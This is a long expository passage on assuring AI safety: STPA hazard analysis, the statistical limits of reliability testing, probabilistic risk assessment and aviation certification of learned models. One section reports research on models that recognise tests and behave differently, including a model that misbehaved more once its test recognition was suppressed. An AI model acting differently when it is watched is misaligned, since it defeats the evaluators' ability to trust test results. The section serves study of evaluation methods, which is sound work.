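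They concluded that the steps of STPA apply "readily" with a few adaptations, mostly at the start of the analysis. The losses had to include harms such as lost privacy or less diverse art as well as injury, and the analysts recommend drawing them from existing catalogues of the harms that algorithms cause. They turned their experience into a step-by-step guide for people with no training in system safety and tested a draft on four graduate students, whose feedback mainly improved its wording. The study did not compare STPA with another method or with a team that used no method.

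### The model stays closed

The analysts did not examine the inside of the model in either the image-generator study or its successor. Rismani and colleagues omitted the text-to-image model's architecture because they found it hard to break into components or to draw as a control structure. According to the 2024 study, an analyst should draw the system's boundary around things that somebody can control, and developers control the training data and the architecture but not what the model learns from them. One of the scientists interviewed in 2022 made much the same point about large models, saying that "the boundaries are not there anymore".

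This narrows the finding that opacity requires few changes to STPA. Opacity did not obstruct the analysts because they never had to look inside the systems. That omission matters little for a sepsis alert, because a doctor and a blood test come between the alert and any treatment of the baby. It matters more for an insulin algorithm that doses without approval, and still more for an AI agent, which carries out long tasks with little supervision and chooses many of its own steps. None of the three cases involved an agent. Rismani and colleagues expect the diagrams to help with agents too, by showing where people have no control, but they propose this as future work.

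### Frontier developers and a pilot at Google

Mylius (2025) examined hazard analysis for frontier models in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, written during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Leading developers' published safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. The frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and list the measures a company will take when a model reaches them. If nobody in the workshop thinks of a particular danger, the framework may have no threshold for it.

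To see what a systematic method would add, Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical deployment from an earlier research paper. The analysis found causes that combined a technical weakness with a human one, and cases in which every process worked as intended but the outcome was still harmful. Mylius concludes that unstructured analysis "may" miss such causes. The caution is appropriate because no second team analysed the same deployment by brainstorming. Companies may also do more in private than they publish.

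Mylius goes further and claims that high confidence in a safety case is impossible without a systematic method. A company could fairly reply that a systematic method does not guarantee completeness either. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that STPA's traceable requirements let an outsider see what the analysts considered and where they stopped.

Mylius cites a pilot at Google, which Falzone and Thomas reported in 2021, to show how much staff time hazard analysis takes. Two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to look for weaknesses in the reliability of Google's services. They found defects whose repair "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if they had done the analysis at the outset.

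The pilot comes closer than any of the AI studies to measuring what matters, because it connects the findings to real incidents. Its result is still a judgement about what would have happened, and one of the method's developers co-wrote the report. The incidents concerned the reliability of large software systems, so the pilot provides little evidence about how well STPA works on a trained model.

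One outage shows the kind of flaw involved. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Sloss (2024), both at Google, describe a program that trims the computing capacity reserved for internal services that do not use their full share. In 2021 another system sent the program a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and the program calculated a new share well below what the service needed. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody was told it was coming. When it took effect, it caused a significant outage. Engineers had worked hard on the program's calculations but much less on its inputs and outputs.

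Falzone and Sloss say that later analyses each took a matter of engineer-weeks and turned up hundreds of scenarios, many of which Google could fix before they caused an outage. Klein (2025), also of Google, said in the summary of the talk *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that using the method during design had "prevented major incidents". These accounts give examples but no outage rates from before and after Google started using the method.

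Google has also found it hard to get its engineers to use STPA. Holthaus, a technical writer there, reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a three-day workshop filled up within days of its announcement, but only about half of the registrants came. Most who attended enjoyed it but did not then try the method on their own systems. In response, Google built a self-service course with short videos and homework.

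### When a language model drafts the analysis

Much of the work in STPA is repetitive, which makes it tempting to automate. Mylius argues that a method with small, documented steps is easier to give to a language model, and easier to check, than an open-ended search for dangers.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built free software for this purpose and described it in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers and report that language models completed STPA tasks "with a high degree of accuracy". This could save time, but this kind of test cannot show whether a model would find a hazard that the engineers missed, because a model that reproduces a human analysis perfectly will also reproduce its omissions.

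*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) gives more reason for caution. Models from five companies carried out standard STPAs of hardware systems, and their thoroughness varied more than threefold. A team could therefore get a much fuller or much thinner analysis by switching to another company's model.

The study also had an automated analyst, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, analyse itself. It listed 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions. Every unsafe action was linked to a hazard and had a constraint to prevent it. These links would be just as complete even if the hazards were wrong, because the software creates an entry for each combination of action and type and then derives a constraint from each applicable entry.

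The software marked none of the 156 entries as not applicable. Human analysts normally strike some out, as the hospital team might for the doctor's signature. Perhaps every action in this system could go wrong in every way. The model may also have written something plausible in each box whether or not it applied, in which case a human reviewer would have to find the entries that don't belong. The software gave a verified reference for 118 of the constraints and left the other 38 without one instead of inventing a source.

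Human analyses are an uncertain standard too. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes how a government sponsor brought in auditors after a very talented team's STPA of a highly consequential information system fell short of what the sponsor wanted. Matching an average human analysis may therefore be a low standard. A better test would copy the blind comparison of HAZOP and STPA. Researchers could give a language model and an experienced team the same system, one with a real incident in its past, and compare which flaws each found. The incident would have to be absent from the model's training data, because the model might otherwise have memorized it.

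### Longer lists and fewer accidents

Most of this research shows that people can apply hazard analysis to AI systems and produce a list of problems. The length of that list is weak evidence of safety. An analyst can double it by splitting each action in two, and in the text-to-image study, two methods that found different problems each produced a list of 47 items. The important outcomes are whether somebody fixes the problems and whether fewer people are harmed as a result, and the AI studies measured neither.

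Defenders of the methods can reply that safety engineers accept similar evidence elsewhere. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis in British airspace, also reports its results as counts. The analysts identified 317 unsafe control actions and derived 432 requirements from the 110 they considered most important. To find out whether STPA suited their own work, aviation authorities had experts from the American, European and Brazilian regulators, NASA and the UN's aviation agency learn the method and examine what others had done with it. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) summarises this expert review, which did not include a trial of whether STPA reduced crashes.

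Nobody runs such a trial in aviation because fatal accidents are too rare for it to give a clear result. Suppose a new method of analysis would halve the rate of fatal accidents on jet airliners. At the 2022 rate, 100 million flights would have about 11 fatal accidents without the method and five or six with it. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that size. The aircraft, the training and the rules would also change over so many flights, and nobody could tell which change had made the difference.

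The reply is fair but incomplete, because the established industries have somewhat better evidence than lists. The blind comparison, for example, tested the methods against a real incident. The air-taxi study identified 56 requirements that existing regulations, policies or procedures did not cover, a claim that a sceptic can check against the rules. None of the AI studies includes an equivalent test against a known incident.

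AI companies can also get direct evidence more easily than airlines can, at least for minor harms, because their products go wrong far more often than airliners crash. Mylius proposes that a company assign one or two people to a single threat, have them carry out an STPA with help from the system's developers, and compare the result with the hazards it had already identified. The company would record the cost and the severity of anything new. It could then seal both lists, release the product with its usual safeguards, and check a year later which list had anticipated more of the incidents.

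## Can testing show that an AI system fails rarely enough?

A hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong, but a team also needs to know how often it does. Running the system many times and counting the failures works well if failures are fairly common, but badly if the acceptable rate is so low that a realistic test will probably contain no failures, because many different failure rates could produce that result.

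Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and that the trials are independent of one another and representative of real use. The chance of surviving one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians ask which value of p would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

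(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability, is about 3/n. If the hospital in the earlier example ran its model on 3,000 past discharges and no draft left out a blood thinner, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. One failure in the test would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

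The same formula works for hours of operation. To show by testing that a flight computer has fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a single computer about 340,000 years.

### Why more debugging does not close the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see a system fail once if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once. Budgets at the time rarely allowed more than ten copies.

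Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which testers fix each bug as it appears, fit a curve to the falling failure rate, and extrapolate the curve to the rate they want. They applied this method to six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the failure rate kept following the curve, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

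Debugging improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In another of the paper's examples, a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold.

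Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that someone who starts with no opinion about the software, and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. Such a person would therefore have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe in the million before the test begins, on some basis other than the test.

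### What aviation relies on besides testing

The one-in-a-billion target is not excessive. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it means roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But the aviation software standard, DO-178B, did not ask manufacturers to show that software errors met the target, because the available methods could not give trustworthy results at that level. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the industry required a very low failure probability and, since nobody could prove it, would adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification".

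The other method is the long chain of work that the first section followed for a flight-control computer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe its verification techniques as slow, expensive and fairly elementary, yet report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. The accidents came from requirements that did not deal with a hazard. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the requirements had not dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor. (Bloomfield and Rushby were writing ten months before the JetBlue A320 dropped its nose, and that incident may yet count against verification.)

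This record is good evidence that the recommended practices work as a whole, but poor evidence about which of them matter. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a 20-year retrospective, found little hard data on how well the practices work. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false.

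Engineers can also design a system so that its safety doesn't depend on one very reliable program. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, analysts could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safeguards had to provide any further reliability the system needed. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British nuclear regulator, recommends the same whole-system view of AI that Dobbe argued for, partly because testing has limited value for a component that has no full specification.

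### A million to one, a billion times a day

Most chatbot failures hurt nobody, so failures per conversation are not directly comparable to failures per flight hour. Suppose a developer decides that one serious failure in a million uses is acceptable. Three million trials without a serious failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the model meets that limit. If people then use the model a billion times a day, that rate would still allow a thousand serious failures every day.

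A thousand failures a day would be a nuisance if they were rude answers, but a scandal if they were wrong drug doses. To show that the system gives no more than one wrong dose a day, a developer would need three billion trials without a wrong dose.

The bound also depends on the formula's assumptions, which hold less well for AI models than for flight computers. One assumption is that the trials resemble real use. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed somewhere with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans. Learning algorithms tend to reduce errors on common cases even if that means more errors on rare ones, so the error rate rises if the rare cases become common. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 times on one unusual type of question and never on anything else. If that type makes up one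 in 10,000 of the test questions, the measured failure rate will be about one in 10 million. If it makes up one in 100 of the questions that customers ask, the failure rate in use will be one in 100,000, which is a hundred times higher.

The formula also assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure. A random test might hit a particular harmful input once in ten billion trials, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it with others. The failure rate then depends on how many attackers there are and how hard they try. Developers respond with red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for such inputs. This is worth doing, but *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that when testers fail to make a model do something dangerous, they have not shown that it cannot. The National Academies report that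 the best systems had not got much beyond 70 percent accuracy on a well-known benchmark of image recognition under attack.

Finally, test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers who fix a bug can be confident that they have not introduced a new fault only if the program then runs for a long time without one appearing. In some large systems with a long history of fixes, the next fix is as likely to make the software less reliable as more reliable. Retraining a model changes many parameters at once, so strictly speaking the developer would have to run all three million trials again. In practice, the old results are still some evidence if the new version is similar to the old one. But Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for ordinary software, and learned parameters make it harder to say what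 has changed.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft computer, some AI models may behave differently because they are being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*, and by 2026 there was good evidence that many models have it to some degree.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained simple statistical classifiers on the internal activity of six models as they processed prompts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model picked out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models use it, because the classifiers might be responding to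 differences in style that have no effect on the answers.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) takes a more direct approach by showing a model transcripts from both tests and real use and asking it which are which. It uses 746 transcripts and generates the test transcripts afresh for each model, so that they reflect how that model behaves.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' awareness of being tested, and safety-related behaviour shifted, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed sentences about being tested in the written reasoning of several openly available models, and the answers hardly changed. When Anthropic suppressed recognition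 of testing in its Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). Models rarely mentioned a test in that paper's own evaluations, but the paper warns that a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

At least one outside evaluator has declined to judge a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports the case, citing Anthropic.

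More trials cannot solve the problem of a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Even three million trials without a failure would show that it rarely fails in tests, but not that it rarely fails with customers. Developers can make tests harder to recognise, for example by building them from records of real use, or they can adjust the model's internal activity so that it treats a test as real use. In 2025, Hua and colleagues used the second approach successfully on a model they had deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. However, they knew which behaviour they were looking for, and a developer checking a new model usually does not.

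### What copying makes possible

AI developers also have advantages that no aircraft manufacturer has. They can run as many identical copies of a model as their computers can handle. They can save the exact input that caused a failure, replay it a thousand times, and change one word at a time to see which changes affect the result. A test that ends in disaster inside a simulation does no real damage and uses only computing time.

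For illustration, if 10,000 copies of an AI system each complete a trial every ten seconds, they finish three million trials in 50 minutes and three billion in about five weeks. At an assumed one cent per trial, the smaller test would cost $30,000 and the larger one $30 million, which is expensive but affordable for a leading developer. Testing AI agents costs much more when each trial is a long task. At $10 per trial, three million trials would cost $30 million.

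Butler and Finelli recognised this possibility. They calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing at the one-in-a-billion level would take about 1.3 years on one machine. They set such systems aside because flight controls need around ten inputs a second or more, and that rate can't be reduced. A model that drafts one discharge list per patient is much closer to the once-a-day system than to flight controls.

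Evidence accumulates even faster after release. A service with a billion uses a day passes three million uses in under five minutes. Developers can release a model to a small share of customers first and watch for failures, but those failures affect real people, and somebody has to notice them.

Testers must also decide whether each answer is correct. Butler and Finelli mention this in passing, but by 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought it had become one of the main limits on testing, because cheap computers had made enormous simulated tests possible. Three million transcripts are too many for people to read, so developers use software, often another language model, to grade them. If the grader misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and the developer can compensate by running twice as many trials. If it always misses one type of failure, no number of trials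 will reveal that type. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would also leave people about 3,000 of the three million transcripts to check.

Inexpensive testing therefore makes it much easier to run enough tests to show a low failure rate when tasks are short, the setting is well defined and answers are easy to check. It helps much less when tasks are long, users are hostile or mistakes look like correct answers.

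### Two safeguards that miss the same errors

Since a very low failure rate is hard to show for one component, it is tempting to combine two ordinary ones. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one draft out of 1,000, and a human reviewer misses one error in 100. If the two are independent, a serious error gets through once in 100,000 drafts:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Testing the model and the reviewer separately appears to require far fewer trials. A team would need about 300,000 failure-free trials to establish the combined rate directly, but only about 3,000 to support the claim about the model and 300 to support the one about the reviewer.

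The saving depends entirely on the model's and the reviewer's failures being independent. The second number in the multiplication has to be the chance that the reviewer misses the kind of error this model makes. The team may have measured the 1 percent by planting obvious mistakes, such as a dose a thousand times too high, but a language model's errors tend to be fluent and plausible. If reviewers miss 30 percent of those, the combined rate is 1/1,000 × 30/100, or 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the original estimate of 1 in 100,000.

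Software engineers made the same mistake with redundant programs. Separate teams would write three versions of a program from one specification, and the system would use the output that most versions agreed on. Butler and Finelli considered versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If independence isn't assumed, the chance of failure in any one hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

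Separate teams can produce related failures even if they never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of cases are hard, and each of two checkers fails on a tenth of the hard cases and never on the easy ones. Each checker then fails once in 1,000 cases overall, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million. The true figure is 1 percent × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that diverse versions improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

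Testing can easily miss that versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and the engineers might conclude that the versions failed independently and that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

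When a human reviews an AI system's drafts, the team can measure the relevant figure, the share of errors that reviewers catch, with moderate effort. It would collect drafts containing errors that the model made in realistic use, mix them with correct drafts, and count how many of the errors reviewers catch. If the model makes one error in 1,000 drafts, collecting 100 errors requires generating about 100,000 drafts. The sample will still contain too few of the most convincing errors, because it can include only errors that somebody has already spotted.

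### Probabilistic risk assessment

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to do this kind of arithmetic for a whole plant or vehicle. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster, estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it, multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add up the results. In an invented example, a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators fail to start one time in 1,000, and the operators then fail to restore cooling one time in ten. That sequence leads to core damage about once in 100,000 years. The analysts can also see which step would be cheapest to improve. The method became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries also use it.

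Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, explain why standard probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a poor fit for general-purpose AI. PRA usually draws on historical failure data and on well-understood parts, such as pumps and circuit breakers. A neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can change with each release, and it may find ways to reach a goal that its designers never considered, so the analysts' list of accident sequences is soon out of date.

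Their adaptation begins by listing an AI system's characteristics: what it can do, what it knows, which tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. For each characteristic, analysts ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while everything else stayed the same. They then trace a path from the characteristic to the people harmed, including indirect effects that spread through institutions. For each path, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

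The bands are an honest way to express ignorance, but the uncertainty multiplies with each step. If a path has four steps and each probability lies within a tenfold range, the highest possible product is 10,000 times the lowest, so two competent teams could reach very different conclusions about the same model. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately accept a loss of precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible when a company is deciding which danger to work on first, but the estimate is weak evidence that a danger is below some limit, because there is no failure record to check it against.

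### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Testing can show that an AI system fails rarely enough only if someone has decided what failure rate is acceptable. Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life. Starr also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risk and leave elected representatives and regulators to decide how much of it the public should bear.

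Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers of taking over the decision about how much risk is acceptable. Both worked at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, and their main concern was military use. They describe a practice they call "safety revisionism", in which companies adopt respected terms such as "safety case" but weaken their meaning. A traditional safety case shows that a system meets a preset limit for one use in one setting. Khlaaf and West say that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead used the safety case to set the limit. Other proposals promised that a model would not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number or defining a catastrophe.

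For contrast, they list the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems. A system may fail between one in ten and one in 100 of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 at the highest. They blame the lack of equivalent limits for AI partly on talk of a race with China, which makes delay look more dangerous than a faulty product.

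Developers have a reasonable reply to part of this. No legislature or regulator has set a general risk limit for AI, so a company cannot be blamed for failing to meet one. Khlaaf and West themselves say that agreeing on limits can take decades. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from traditional safety engineering and criticise AI developers for relying on weak tests, also accept that the traditional approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Aviation cannot demonstrate the failure rate it requires for software either, but unlike AI developers, airlines can point to decades of safe flights.

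The two sides also disagree about what to measure. Khlaaf and West regard many of the dangers that developers test for, such as a model that undermines human control, as speculative, and they want to measure hazards tied to a specific use instead. That approach makes sense for a model that helps select military targets, but it would leave out a model that gives dangerous help to a stranger. The harm in that case comes from the model doing what the user asked, so a rate of failure on demand does not capture it.

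They also reject average human performance as the standard, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This seems too strict as a general rule. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that surgeons make a fair number of mistakes, so a moderately reliable surgical robot could still reduce the danger to patients. The comparison would have to count the new types of error the robot makes as well as the human errors it avoids.

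Khlaaf and West still have the stronger argument on the central charge. By the 3/n rule, a company could support a claim at the highest safety integrity level with between 30,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure. That is inexpensive for a model doing short tasks, so the cost of testing does not explain the missing numbers. But the company would first have to name a specific use, so that the trials could resemble it, and accept a limit set by someone else. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that when the evidence cannot support a strict requirement, society can choose a looser one, at least for a system's early years, if it does so openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk.

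## Can engineers argue that a system is safe when they cannot read its design?

Nobody can test a flight computer for billions of hours, so confidence in it has to come mostly from engineers' knowledge of how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, roughly estimate how much that knowledge adds. Littlewood and Strigini showed that for someone who knows nothing about the program, n hours without a failure give only even odds of another n hours without one. But if engineers have examined the design and are 95 percent confident that it contains no dangerous faults, the same n hours make another 10n hours without a failure likely.

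A tenfold gain is enough to put an aircraft into service, because few copies of a new airliner fly in the first year. If they log 100,000 hours between them, 10,000 hours of testing beforehand would be enough. A first year without a failure then supports the next million hours, and so on as the fleet grows. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving cars, has criticised this kind of reasoning but accepts it where the initial confidence is well founded. He points out, however, that the earliest users bear the most risk.

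The 95 percent figure is the engineers' own judgement, and aviation's safety record suggests that such judgements have mostly been sound. Engineers base that confidence on tracing, structural testing and separation, which all depend on a design that people can read.

### Tracing and coverage

American and European regulators accept DO-178C as the standard for software on aircraft. Engineers assign each program a level from A (its failure could be catastrophic) to E (its failure would not affect safety). Higher levels require more evidence.

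An invented requirement for thrust reversers, which slow an airliner after landing and must not open in flight, might be that they stay locked unless sensors on both main landing-gear legs register the aircraft's weight. A programmer writes a line of code that releases the lock if both sensors register weight. The team records which requirement the line serves and which tests check it. They also check that every line of code traces back to a requirement, and somebody has to explain or remove any that doesn't.

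The team then measures how much of the program's structure the tests have exercised. A single test with weight on both legs would run the line but would not reveal that the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". At level A, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Here, that takes three tests: weight on both legs, on the left only, and on the right only. The "or" version fails the last two because it releases the lock when only one leg bears weight.

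Suppose a neural network has to recognise a runway in a camera image. Its code is a short set of instructions for multiplying and adding, which engineers can trace and test like any other code. But its ability to recognise runways lies in its parameters, and no particular parameter corresponds to that requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, describes the low-level design that the machine develops as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

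Measuring test coverage is no more informative. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every neuron in a network helps process every input, so one test can achieve 100 percent coverage. Testing a network on a single photograph of a runway would achieve full coverage but reveal almost nothing about how the network would handle the next photograph.

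Developers can trace the data instead. EASA's guidance calls for records that connect each version of a model to its training runs and back to the raw data, and for evidence that the data suit the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. These records help investigators find out why a model went wrong. They are less useful for predicting what it will do, because the data are in effect the specification, and the National Academies point out that this specification is always incomplete. For example, one network meant to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Nobody had written that rule into the code, so a reviewer could not have found it there.

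### Keeping the critical parts apart

Engineers also try to keep the safety-critical part of a system small and protect it from the rest. For example, a fault in an airliner's film player should not be able to affect the flight controls. This practice, called partitioning, limits how far a fault can spread and how much software needs the most expensive scrutiny.

Engineers must show that any code beyond the requirements is harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that needs a few trigonometric functions but includes the whole mathematical library. The unused functions are a small problem because engineers can list them and check that nothing calls them.

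A language model has the same problem on a much larger scale. A hospital that wants discharge lists gets a model that can also write poems, argue about politics and produce computer code. Hardly any of these abilities come from the hospital's requirements. The same parameters contribute to many of them, so engineers cannot isolate the abilities that matter for medicines or show that the others never influence a list.

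### What it means to repair a model

Engineers can usually work out the consequences of switching to a stronger bolt. The new bolt must carry a known load and fit the same hole, and the team rechecks the parts it touches. Changing a line of code is riskier, but engineers can use the tracing records to find which requirements and tests involve that line, and the partitions to see where its effects should stop. Engineers call this process impact analysis.

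A regulator's orders are useful in large part because faults can be repaired locally. Using a statistical model that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, Bishop found that detecting and repairing faults can greatly improve long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. This result depends on plausible assumptions about the repairs, which are harder to defend for a learned model.

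Suppose the hospital's model sometimes omits blood thinners. The developer can collect examples of the mistake, add the right answers and train the model further. The algorithm adjusts parameters that also affect how the model handles antibiotics, kidney tests and everything else. Most side effects may be tiny, but if the model performs 1,000 kinds of task, and retraining has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of making each one noticeably worse, the chance that at least one gets worse is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The developer will discover the problem only if the tests include that task.

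Engineers therefore have less power to change the design of a model than that of a bolt. An engineer can order more training and say what it should achieve, but must test the model to find out what else has changed. The effects are more predictable when the engineer requires the company to withdraw a feature, restrict who may use it, or add an outside check, such as the hospital's comparison of the draft with the earlier medicines. Going back to a previous version, as Airbus did with the A320's software, also works for a model if the old version did not have the same fault.

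Even these orders need careful record-keeping. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, warns that AI makes a system more complex, which can harm its integrity when somebody modifies it. The IET recommends strict version control for the data and training tools as well as the software. Under EASA's guidance, a manufacturer that moves an unchanged model to a different computer must still do an impact analysis, because the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

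### What the standards allow

Aviation regulators have so far been open to learned components only for narrow tasks whose failure would do limited harm. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA would not at first accept machine learning at levels A or B, the two most demanding. At lower levels, it would accept only models that developers train in advance on labelled examples and then leave unchanged. The model would also have to meet every requirement of its own level, even as part of a larger, safer system.

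EASA has published general guidance and intends to approve products under it, while the FAA is learning from individual products. One of these, from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function as a trial because it is level D and the pilot makes the decision. The company described the network, its training data, its intended operating conditions and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

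The two regulators would like a common standard. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write industry standards for aviation, has worked on the subject since 2019. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE were dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The first issue will go no higher than level C. It excludes models that keep learning in service and leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue.

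The FAA has doubts about the draft's focus on how developers build a model. The agency also wants evidence about the finished product, such as how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This is reasonable because a careful process is harder to rely on when nobody can read the result, whereas reviewers of conventional software can examine both the process and the resulting code. EASA is moving towards domain-specific requirements for AI, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

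Carmakers had to deal with learned components earlier, because self-driving cars rely on them for perception. ISO 21448, an automotive standard, covers harm caused by cars that are working as designed, for example when a sensor cannot handle an unusual scene. A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires developers to support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. McDermid and colleagues regard most work of this kind as an extension of established safety engineering, but say adapting it fast enough is proving hard.

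IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, fits AI less well. According to the IET, the techniques for building a learned model differ so much from those that conventional safety standards recommend that developers will have to fill the gap with "alternative safety arguments". In 2024, the IET found no generally agreed norms for good practice. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety that year, but it provides information and sets no requirements.

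These documents suit an altitude adviser much better than a chatbot. The adviser takes a few known inputs and produces one type of output, which engineers can check against the right answer from an older algorithm. Regulators also approve software only as part of a larger product. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and examines a program in its role aboard a particular aircraft. A general-purpose model has no such role when its developer finishes it.

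In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby divide conventional assurance into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse hazards, set safety requirements, check that those requirements address the hazards, specify how the system will work, verify the finished system, and assemble the overall case. Engineers cannot read the design of a learned component, which mainly makes specification and verification difficult. For a general-purpose model, the first five steps are difficult too, because nobody knows where people will use it.

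Opacity therefore interferes most with verification, the step with the best record in aviation. Engineers would still have to analyse the hazards and write good safety requirements, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider extremely difficult even for conventional systems.

### Safety of a model and safety of a use

McDermid and colleagues compare the two kinds of work that could fill these gaps: downstream analysis of a system in use and upstream work on the model itself.

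| | Safety of a use | Safety of a model |
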